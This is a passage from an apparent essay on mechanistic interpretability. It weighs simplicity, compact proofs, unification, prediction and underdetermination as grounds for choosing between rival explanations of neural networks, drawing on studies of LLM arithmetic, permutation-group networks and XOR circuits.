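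Ayonrinde and colleagues also require more than brevity. People must be able to understand each item separately, because nobody could keep track of the interactions among thousands of items. This is sensible for a useful explanation, but it reflects the limits of human memory, and training does not push a network to satisfy it.

### The price of an exception

Description length can also serve as the complexity $k(E)$ in the hard-to-vary score, $\log_2 P(x \mid E) - k(E)$. No small edit to $E$ should raise this score.

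For example, an explanation that gives the data a log probability of −40 and takes 60 bits to state scores −100. A researcher notices that adding an exception raises the log probability to −25. If the exception takes 25 bits to state, the total is −25 − 85 = −110, so she rejects it, even though it makes the data about 33,000 times as probable. But another description language might have a short expression for exceptions of this kind, so that stating this one takes only 5 bits. The total is then −25 − 65 = −90, and she accepts the exception, although the experiments and the network are the same.

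The usual reply is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. The shortest programs for the same output in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. With enough data, differences in fit will exceed any constant. But a translator can easily take hundreds of bits, while two accounts of what an attention head does may differ by only a few bits. If the two accounts fit all possible data equally well, more data won't help.

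Researchers usually describe circuits in English, which can affect which mechanisms look simple. English has short expressions for names and repetition, so "find the repeated name and suppress it" looks simple. It has no short expression for whatever the MLPs contribute to the same task, which may be partly why that contribution looks complicated.

### Arguments that simpler explanations are truer

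The hard-to-vary score has a Bayesian interpretation. If the prior probability of an explanation is proportional to $2^{-k(E)}$, the explanation with the highest score is also the most probable. This leaves open why anyone should have such a prior.

Richard Swinburne argued in *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth* (1997) that rational prediction depends on simplicity. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations equally well but disagree about what will happen next. Yet people are justified in expecting some outcomes more than others. When theories are equal in fit, scope and agreement with background knowledge, only simplicity can separate them, so Swinburne concluded that simplicity must be evidence of truth. He thought this was a basic principle that people know without needing evidence.

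The first two premises are hard to deny, but they only show that people need some way of ranking theories that fit equally well. They don't show which measure of simplicity to use, and sparsity and description length can rank the same two dictionaries in opposite orders. Research on neural networks also rarely meets Swinburne's condition that other things are equal, because researchers know the architecture exactly, know a good deal about the training, and can usually run another experiment.

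Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s suggests a more mathematical argument for favouring simplicity. He gave each program a prior probability that halves with every additional bit of length. Predictions made with this prior have a limited total error on data from any computable source, and the limit is lower if the source has a short program. But any prior that gives the true source some probability comes with a similar guarantee, including one that favours an arbitrary selection of long programs. Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's result therefore does not justify Occam's razor. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the data have a computable source, which is not an assumption about simplicity in the ordinary sense.

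Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a different kind of argument for simplicity in 1994, based on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit chance features of a sample, which worsens its predictions about new data. Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, the log-likelihood of a model's best fit minus its number of parameters estimates its predictive accuracy. If a three-parameter model has a log-likelihood of −40 and a ten-parameter model has one of −35, their scores are −43 and −45, so we should expect the simpler model to predict better.

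This is the best of the general arguments because its assumptions are explicit and checkable. But its conclusion is about prediction, and a false model can predict better than the true one when data are scarce. The penalty also stays at seven parameters however much data there is, while any real advantage in fit keeps growing. Interpretability researchers can usually generate as many inputs as they like, so they should rarely need the penalty. The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, so it gives no reason to expect that a simple account of fifteen sentence templates will hold for other kinds of sentence, which is where researchers would most like help.

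In other work, including *Ockham's Razors* (2015), Sober argued that simplicity is evidence only when background facts about the subject make it so. Biologists, for example, often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. This is good practice if changes are rare. But Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that if some lineages change much faster than others, the method can favour the wrong tree, with stronger support as data accumulate.

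Sober's view seems right, and it means the case for simplicity in interpretability depends on how training works. If training tends to produce simple mechanisms, researchers have a good reason to expect them.

### Does training favour simple mechanisms?

The background fact people cite most often is that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states this claim in its title. A function here is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output allow $2^{128}$ possible functions, most of which have no description much shorter than a list of their outputs.

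*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights and looked at which functions the networks computed. They tended to be simple, because many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. If training picks from the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to how many settings produce each one, trained networks will have the same bias.

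*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), a study of how training selects functions, notes that the bias toward simplicity helps only with structured data and will probably hurt on more random data. It also describes the general justification of Occam's razor as disputed. So the claim about networks is the local kind that Sober asks for.

The experiment with random weights shows that more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, but a simple function can have a complicated mechanism. For example, a table of 10,000 entries can give the sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which is the same function a short addition program computes by a very different mechanism. To support a claim about mechanisms, one would have to show that most of the settings that produce the same function do so in a simple way.

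Simple mechanisms might even be less likely than complex ones. A mechanism with many redundant parts can tolerate changes to any one of them, so there may be more ways to build it than to build a simpler mechanism for the same task. The eight Backup heads in the indirect object circuit would fit this idea. This is speculative, but no more so than assuming that simplicity carries over from functions to mechanisms.

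### How language models do arithmetic

Addition and subtraction are good test cases because they are simple functions and people know short algorithms for them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely.

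Most of their detailed results are for Meta's Llama3-8B. They used patching to find a circuit, which had a faithfulness of 0.96. In that circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for each arithmetic operation. They then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. It is active for "226 − 68 =", along with neurons that respond to other properties of the problem. Each raises the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the answer.

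Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. They also studied saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The heuristics were already responsible for most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage where it did arithmetic well, so they did not replace an earlier, tidier algorithm.

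This is good evidence that the neurons matter in the way their types suggest. The evidence that they are only a collection of rules is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types by looking at the response patterns, and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a type exceeded 60%. They also expected the model to fail on problems that few heuristics covered, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons did contribute slightly less in total to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong.

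Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a much simpler account. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They argue that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Together, $a$ itself and a sine and cosine for each circle make nine quantities, which describe a kind of helix. The models then combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock, and read the answer from it.

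To test this, they patched the fitted helix for $a$ into a run with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the model's real activation and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary that had the same number of dimensions. In GPT-J, they found that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum and that later MLPs mostly read from it.

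A researcher who favours simplicity would choose this account over a list of 3,200 neurons for each operation. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that turns the two helices into one. They think the models use trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b,$$

but did not manage to isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they say that the clock may be one of several methods that work together.

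The two accounts may also be partly compatible. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and could do so by reading the circle of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features are part of the mechanism. The accounts still differ on whether the model first computes the sum and then reads it out in pieces, or whether many rules contribute to the answer without any central calculation. For GPT-J, the division between earlier and later MLPs favours the first view, and simplicity adds nothing to that evidence.

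Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Modular Arithmetic* that models compute the units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of neurons. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, changing only the last digit. But such swaps produced the intended answer in only 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. In Llama 3 8B, the addition groups together contained about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient. The main experiments also left out problems with carrying, where the sum in one digit position affects the next.

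*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, carries when adding three ten-digit numbers. It proposes that for each digit the model estimates a continuous quantity, the total coming from the columns to the right, and rounds it down to get the carry. If the total is 1.51, the carry is 1. The estimate is noisy, so a total of 0.98 can easily come out above 1 and make the digit too large by one. This proposal is attractively simple because it explains the common off-by-one errors with a single noisy quantity. The main evidence is that the model's final-layer activations vary smoothly with this quantity. This shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes carries by rounding it.

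These four accounts concern different models and ranges of numbers, so several could be true. The mechanism may also depend on the form of the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that other researchers found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers to the end of a direct sum but is not sufficient for word problems or code. So a simple mechanism found on one format may be a small part of what the model does in general.

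A method that is simple for people may also be awkward for a network. Llama3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it would have to recover the digits before it could add them one at a time, as children learn to do. Rotating points on circles may suit a network that represents numbers as directions, even though it looks like an elaborate way to add. If training favours simple mechanisms at all, it presumably favours those that are simple to build from attention heads and MLPs. Researchers who rely on simplicity would have to measure it in those terms, and none of the three measures does so automatically.

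### Compact proofs

Compact proofs use simplicity without assuming that simple explanations are more probable in advance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judge a proof by its tightness (how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy) and its length (how much computation it takes to check).

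In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

Each proof combines a program that computes a figure from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that this figure can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Researchers use the explanation to decide which parts of the calculation the program can simplify. For instance, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, the program does not have to check every order separately. The program must use the most damaging possible value for whatever it leaves out, which makes this a much harsher test than ablation with average values.

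The table gives average results for some of their proofs, with length in basic arithmetic operations:

| Proof | Use of the explanation | Length | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Separates the paths through the network and ignores most differences in order | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
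| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | The same | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. If the network lacked the regularities that the proof exploits, the proof's worst-case assumptions would have made the guarantee much weaker. A short, tight proof is therefore strong evidence for those regularities. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs treating attention as depending on size alone gave better guarantees for networks in which that was closer to the truth.

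A loose guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same understanding of the network and about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The difference comes from a better way of bounding a sum, so the score partly measures the skill of whoever writes the proof. There is also no fixed rule for trading tightness against length. Someone who prefers the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one judges that 25 more points of guaranteed accuracy are worth sixteen times the computation. The hard-to-vary score similarly depends on the penalty chosen for an exception.

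The main limitation is scale. One of the matrices in these networks is a product of several others, and a simple approximation to it has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors do not build up in a network. If so, even a correct account of a large model might not yield a useful proof.

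Wu and colleagues later applied the method to other small networks trained on group operations, and Yip and colleagues applied it to the MLP of a one-layer network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Yip and colleagues found that the MLP uses a form of numerical integration to get from one trigonometric function to another. Finding this mechanism did not require assuming that it was simple, and few people would have guessed it.

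A compact proof could in principle help decide between the clock and the bag of heuristics, since an account that left out an essential step should give a weak guarantee. But GPT-J has 28 layers, each with an MLP, and worst-case errors would grow through them. With present techniques, the minimum accuracy guaranteed under either account would probably be close to zero.

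## Generality, unification and successful prediction

When researchers can't settle a question by simplicity or proof, they often favour the more general explanation. An explanation may be general because it covers many behaviours of one model, because the same mechanism recurs in many models, or because it succeeds on data that nobody used to build it. It can be general in one of these ways but not the others. For example, the indirect object circuit covers a single task in a single model, but Wang and colleagues used it to predict correctly that repeating both names would cause the model to make mistakes.

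### One explanation for several results

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the first kind of generality by co-explanation and unification. Co-explanation is the term in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's equation for how much better an explanation predicts the results together than separately. Unification is the co-explanation one should expect, on average, if an explanation $E$ is true.

Suppose two experiments can each come out positive or negative with equal chance. According to one explanation, the results always match, and according to another, they are independent. Both come out positive, which has a probability of 1/2 under the first explanation and 1/4 under the second. The first therefore has a co-explanation of $\log_2 2$, or one bit, and its probability relative to the second doubles. Two negative results would give it the same co-explanation, so its unification is also one bit.

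On a third explanation, the results always differ. Its unification is also one bit, but two positive results refute it. An explanation's unification is fixed before anyone runs the experiment, and here two contradictory explanations have the same amount, so unification alone can't be evidence for either. Co-explanation can be evidence because it depends on the results.

Wayne Myrvold worked out how much this adds in "A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification" (2003). The support that two results $e_1$ and $e_2$ give a hypothesis $h$ is the sum of what each gives separately and an extra term,

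$$U = \log \frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid h)}{P(e_1 \mid h)\,P(e_2 \mid h)} - \log \frac{P(e_1, e_2)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)}.$$

The first part is co-explanation. The second subtracts any connection people already expected between the results. Suppose "always match" and "independent" each start with a probability of 1/2. Neither result alone changes these probabilities, but the two together raise the probability of "always match" to 2/3.

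In a later paper, Myrvold distinguished this from tracing several results to a common origin, and argued that Bayesian updating gives extra support only for the first. The hypothesis that the results always match gets one bit of extra support without explaining why they match. A hypothesis that traces both results to one attention head, and therefore predicts that they match, gets only the same bit. This is awkward for interpretability researchers, who want to know about the mechanism behind the connection, because the evidence supports the connection itself.

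Philip Kitcher gave unification a bigger role in "Explanatory Unification" (1981). He held that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. But a pattern such as "God wanted this to happen, and what God wants happens" is too permissive, because it fits every fact. Kitcher therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can fill their blanks.

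One permissive explanatory pattern in interpretability is that the model has a feature for X, the feature was active, and so the model wrote about X. With a dictionary of millions of items and some freedom in naming them, a researcher could apply this pattern to almost any output. The pattern becomes more stringent if the researcher predicts which inputs will activate the item and what suppressing it will do.

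A flexible explanation can become less well supported relative to a rigid one as it covers more results. Suppose three experiments can each come out positive or negative, which makes eight possible patterns. A rigid explanation predicts exactly the pattern that occurs, while a flexible one has a different setting for each pattern, and its author chooses the setting after seeing the results. Both fit perfectly, but if the eight settings were equally probable beforehand, the flexible explanation gave the actual pattern a probability of only 1/8, so the results favour the rigid one by 8 to 1. With ten experiments and a setting for every pattern, they favour it by 1,024 to 1.

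Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt a measure of ad hoc additions from Samuel Schindler. For a hypothesis $H$ added to an explanation $E$ to deal with awkward data, the measure is $P(H) - P(H \mid E, B)$, where $B$ is background theory. It is positive for additions that the rest of the theory makes less likely, but zero for additions that the theory has no bearing on, which include many convenient exceptions.

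### Prediction and accommodation

Success on new data, the third kind of generality, is the virtue called fruitfulness. Most scientists are more impressed by a theory that predicts a result than by one built to accommodate it. It isn't obvious why prediction should count for more, because the logical relation between theory and result is the same in both cases.

John Worrall argued that whether a result supports a theory depends on how scientists used it to build the theory, not on when they learned it. When scientists use a result to set an adjustable part of a theory, the result supports that setting, given the rest of the theory, but it doesn't support the rest. A result known for decades can still support a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. In the flexible explanation above, the author can use the results to identify which of the eight settings is right if the general idea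 is right, but the results are not evidence for the general idea.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a more practical reason for valuing successful prediction in 2004. A theorist who fits a theory to existing data may also fit the data's accidental features, and success on new data is evidence that this didn't happen. If we can check for overfitting in another way, such as with Akaike's penalty for adjustable parameters, prediction may have no further advantage.

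Deborah Mayo's criterion is whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Data used to build a claim can also test it severely. A teacher who calculates her class's average from its scores uses every score to build the claim, but the method could hardly have given her the wrong average. Conversely, a correct new prediction gives a hypothesis little support if its rivals predicted it too. Mayo's criterion seems the most useful of the three for neural networks, where researchers can produce new inputs whenever they like, which makes novelty easy to achieve.

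*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a machine translation model that can be read either as using a person's profession as a proxy for gender or as representing gender directly. Both readings are reproducible. To decide between them, researchers need to test the model on unfamiliar inputs for which the readings predict different behaviour.

Predictions can also succeed when the mechanism claim that suggests them is false. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. All the models classified familiar kinds of string almost perfectly, but they differed in which rule they followed on strings like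 ")(", which have equal numbers but don't nest.

Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention picked out the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones, which is the sign of bad nesting. As predicted, models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types suppressed the rule. The heads were therefore a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though some of them did not carry it out. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to predict behaviour and do not insist on a true mechanism. Anyone who wants the mechanism has to ask whether the successful prediction supports the claim that these heads carry out the rule or the claim that models with these heads follow it.

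### Two explanations of the same networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi drew up their list of virtues in response to a case involving small networks that combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group $S_5$. Each network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and must identify $ab$, the result of doing $b$ and then $a$. It has one hidden layer, and researchers can run it on all 14,400 possible inputs.

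Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with what mathematicians call representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
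3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. This is highest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

The explanation is unifying because the algorithm works for any finite group. Modular addition, or addition on a clock face, is the special case in which the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm also covers the trigonometric method that earlier researchers had found in networks that do this task.

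The evidence for the algorithm also looked good. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the algorithm's predictions from two representations, the one-dimensional "sign" and the four-dimensional "standard", explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. The network's input tables used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly the number these two representations need. When they removed the part of the hidden activity that corresponded to $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation, the network's loss rose from almost nothing to 7.55, worse than random guessing. When they replaced the relevant activity with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. The evidence for step 2 was weak, because they did not work out in detail how the neurons multiplied the matrices, and $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that were supposed to calculate it.

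In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and proposed a different mechanism, in which most neurons check where a single object ends up. For example, a neuron might check whether $ab$ moves the object in place 1 to place 5. First $b$ moves that object to some place $k$, then $a$ moves whatever is in some place $k'$ to place 5, so the object ends up in place 5 exactly when $k = k'$. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possibilities for $k'$ and the opposite values to those for $k$, so the two values add up to zero exactly when $k = k'$.

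There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together they identify $ab$ without any matrix multiplication. The set of permutations that move object 1 to place 5 is a coset, and a neuron of this kind gives the same value to every permutation in a coset. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that used several other kinds of coset.

The neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so on this account a single neuron cannot distinguish a match from a negative mismatch and needs a partner with the signs reversed. If this limits the network, it should do better when its neurons output the absolute value of their input. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect that improvement. Stander and colleagues tested the prediction by making this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

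They also removed the neurons that did not follow cosets, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. They could not find the matrices or the multiplication, except in the simple case of the sign representation. They showed that a network that counts shared cosets would produce outputs that correlate with those of the matrix algorithm. Their account therefore covered most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence and some further results, which made it the better of the two when judged by co-explanation.

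### A unified account and its proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had observed real properties of the neurons but missed how the neurons work together. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the permutations rearrange five objects. Each neuron projects one of these vectors, after the matrix has moved it, onto a fixed direction. The neuron's values are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed, because the vector can end up in only five positions.

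Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a neuron's input weights must have this structure if they have both of the earlier properties. So as a description of a single neuron's input weights, the unified account is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations combined, and it can't be more probable than they are, however much more satisfying it is.

It adds an account of how the neurons fit together. A full circuit has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of the five vectors. They all measure along the same direction, and their output weights match their input weights so that, for certain representations, the total is provably highest at the right answer.

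This also explained why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than the other four-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the two about equally often. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation's smallest set of vectors has five members while the other's has ten, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other. Ranking all the representations of $S_5$ by the size of their smallest set matches how often networks learned them, but ranking them by dimension does not.

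Chughtai and colleagues published those frequencies before the unified account existed, but Wu and colleagues appear to have derived their account from the networks' weights. On Worrall's view, the frequencies therefore support it as strongly as a new prediction would. The frequencies also suggest that training favours what takes few neurons to build, a measure of simplicity that neither group started with.

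Wu and colleagues then turned their account into compact proofs. A program labels each neuron with its place in the account, builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly, and calculates how far the real network could depart from it. The labels come from the same weights the proof covers, so this is accommodation in the ordinary sense. But it is also a severe test, because wrong labels can never raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, and a false account would be unlikely to produce a high guarantee.

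Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The unified account gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The guarantee was zero for roughly half of the 100. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did depart from the account: the neurons did not share one direction, or some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all the networks they examined had both of the properties that the account unifies. Someone who accepted the account because it unifies these properties would have wrongly applied it to 45 of the 100 networks.

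The accuracy guarantee derived from the coset account was zero for every network. Like other loose guarantees, this is only weak evidence against the account, and Wu and colleagues grant that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. This is a better reason for doubt, because it shows that a false account could pass the original interventions, even though they were new and well chosen.

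Unification therefore helped mainly in finding the account, since it gave Wu and colleagues a reason to ask how both sets of observations could be true of the same neurons. Their evidence for the account came from the weights, the frequencies and the proofs. The proofs also showed which networks the account holds for, something no explanatory virtue could have shown.

More recently, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, made their predictions before training. They used the group's multiplication table to calculate which dimensions the network's input tables need, then confined some networks to the wrong dimensions and calculated the highest accuracy these could reach. Across 163 configurations, the trained networks came within 3% of the calculated figure on average. In one setup, all ten networks got exactly 149 of 8,640 test questions right. The predictions were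 precise, but as Jeong and colleagues recognise, the highest possible accuracy depends only on what information reaches the network, so any mechanism that used this information well would have reached it.

Jeong and colleagues also predicted how long training takes. These networks memorise their training examples quickly but only much later start to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. The researchers started some networks closer to the right dimensions, fitted a formula to the delays, and used it to predict when ordinary networks would succeed. The formula gave 63,158 training steps, and the actual median was 64,050. Four other formulas they had listed in advance were off by at least 29%. They do not know the mechanism behind the formula, and its exponent changed from 3.2 to 4.4 on a second set of runs.

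Their theory allowed two equally good outcomes, one for each four-dimensional representation. All twenty ordinary networks ended up with the standard representation, and Jeong and colleagues say they do not know why. Wu and colleagues' count of 25 neurons against 100 is an obvious possible explanation. If it is correct, the unified account explains data that nobody had in 2024. The preference isn't strong, though. When Jeong and colleagues started networks slightly closer to the other representation, all ten switched to it.

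### Mechanisms that recur across models

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same mechanisms. They distinguished strong universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but differ in the details. Across seven groups and two architectures, every network fitted their matrix algorithm. But which representations the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied even when only the random starting weights differed. They concluded that only weak universality holds.

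The later dispute makes the first half of that conclusion less secure. The same measurements recurred in network after network, but there was still no good evidence for the multiplication step. When researchers apply one method to many networks, a mistake in how they interpret its results recurs too. Finding the same thing in fifty networks supports a mechanism claim only if the check in each network could have exposed an error.

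It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits might correspond:

| Axis | What the models share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Earlier researchers found induction heads in models of various sizes |
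| Developmental | Components that appear at the same stage of training | Strong in Trott's own study |
| Positional | Components in the same layers, or at the same relative depth | Weak in Trott's own study; better for induction heads |
| Relational | Components that connect to others in the same way | Induction heads work with previous-token heads; models trained on different languages have similar circuits |
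| Configurational | Components in the same region of weight or activation space | None offered |

The relational evidence from induction heads is partly a matter of definition, because researchers define an induction circuit as one that contains both kinds of head.

Trott's own study concerns heads that attend to the preceding token. It covers four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released for research, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between sizes. Larger models developed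 the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

The high correlations are a little less striking than they look, since any two curves that start low and level off at about the same time will correlate well. The bigger limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that the study measured only where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The study is therefore good evidence that an attention pattern develops on a regular schedule, but it leaves open whether the models share a mechanism.

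*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) provides some evidence on the configurational axis. It describes a way to translate one model's activations into another's, and reports that a direction found in the first model can then steer or read the second about as well as the second model's own direction. This worked across five families of models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The directions need not lie in the same place, but they correspond under the translation. The translation transfers poorly to kinds of text it was not fitted to, so the correspondence holds region by region. A direction that steers both models shows what each responds to, but the models could still produce that response through different steps.

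## Rival mechanisms that are equally virtuous

Wu and colleagues could make progress on the permutation networks because the rival accounts had different implications for the weights. Sometimes, though, incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. If the explanations are also equally simple and general, the virtues give no reason to choose between them either.

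Statisticians call an inference problem identifiable if complete evidence would single out one answer. Each possible answer $\theta$ implies a probability distribution $P_\theta$ over the observations, and different answers must imply different distributions:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}.$$

A problem can fail this condition no matter how much data there is. Suppose a scientist can measure only the sum of two quantities, and each measurement is slightly off. More measurements will bring her estimate closer to the true sum, say 10, but she would need a different kind of measurement to learn whether the quantities are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6.

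Interpretability researchers are in an unusually good position to distinguish between rival explanations of a network, because they can read every weight and make any intervention they like. When explanations tie on the tests researchers have chosen to run, other tests may still separate them.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria in interpretability single out one explanation. Their main example is a small network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. An explanation had to identify the logical operations, such as AND and OR, that the network uses to compute the answer, and the neurons that perform them.

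Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did. Méloux and colleagues accepted a circuit if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and an interpretation if every neuron's activations matched its proposed operation. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. They patch those neurons with activations from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues accepted only perfect matches between the predicted and actual outputs.

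Each strategy has two steps, and none of the four steps had a unique result:

| Strategy | What was not unique | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 |
| Circuit first | The interpretation of a given circuit | 536 on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Both of the two they tried |
| Algorithm first | The neurons that carry it out | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

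The first strategy alone gave 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each task.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues give more detail for another XOR network of the same size, where 4 of 56 candidate algorithms passed. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two shortest are

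$$\neg(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_1 \vee x_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee \neg(x_1 \vee x_2)\big).$$

Two of the four algorithms use the same neurons in the same way and differ only in which activation level counts as 1 and which as 0. The other two are longer versions of this pair with redundant steps, and they differ from each other in the same way.

Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret a neuron's activations. In one circuit from this network, a second-layer neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. The neuron computes "not both" if researchers count the middle activation as 1, and XOR itself if they count it as 0.

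Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. On one reading of the same circuit, two first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither". Whenever the second neuron is 1, the first is too, because if neither input is 1, they are not both 1. A later neuron that copies the first will therefore behave like one that computes "first or second". A researcher could distinguish the two interpretations by forcing the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1.

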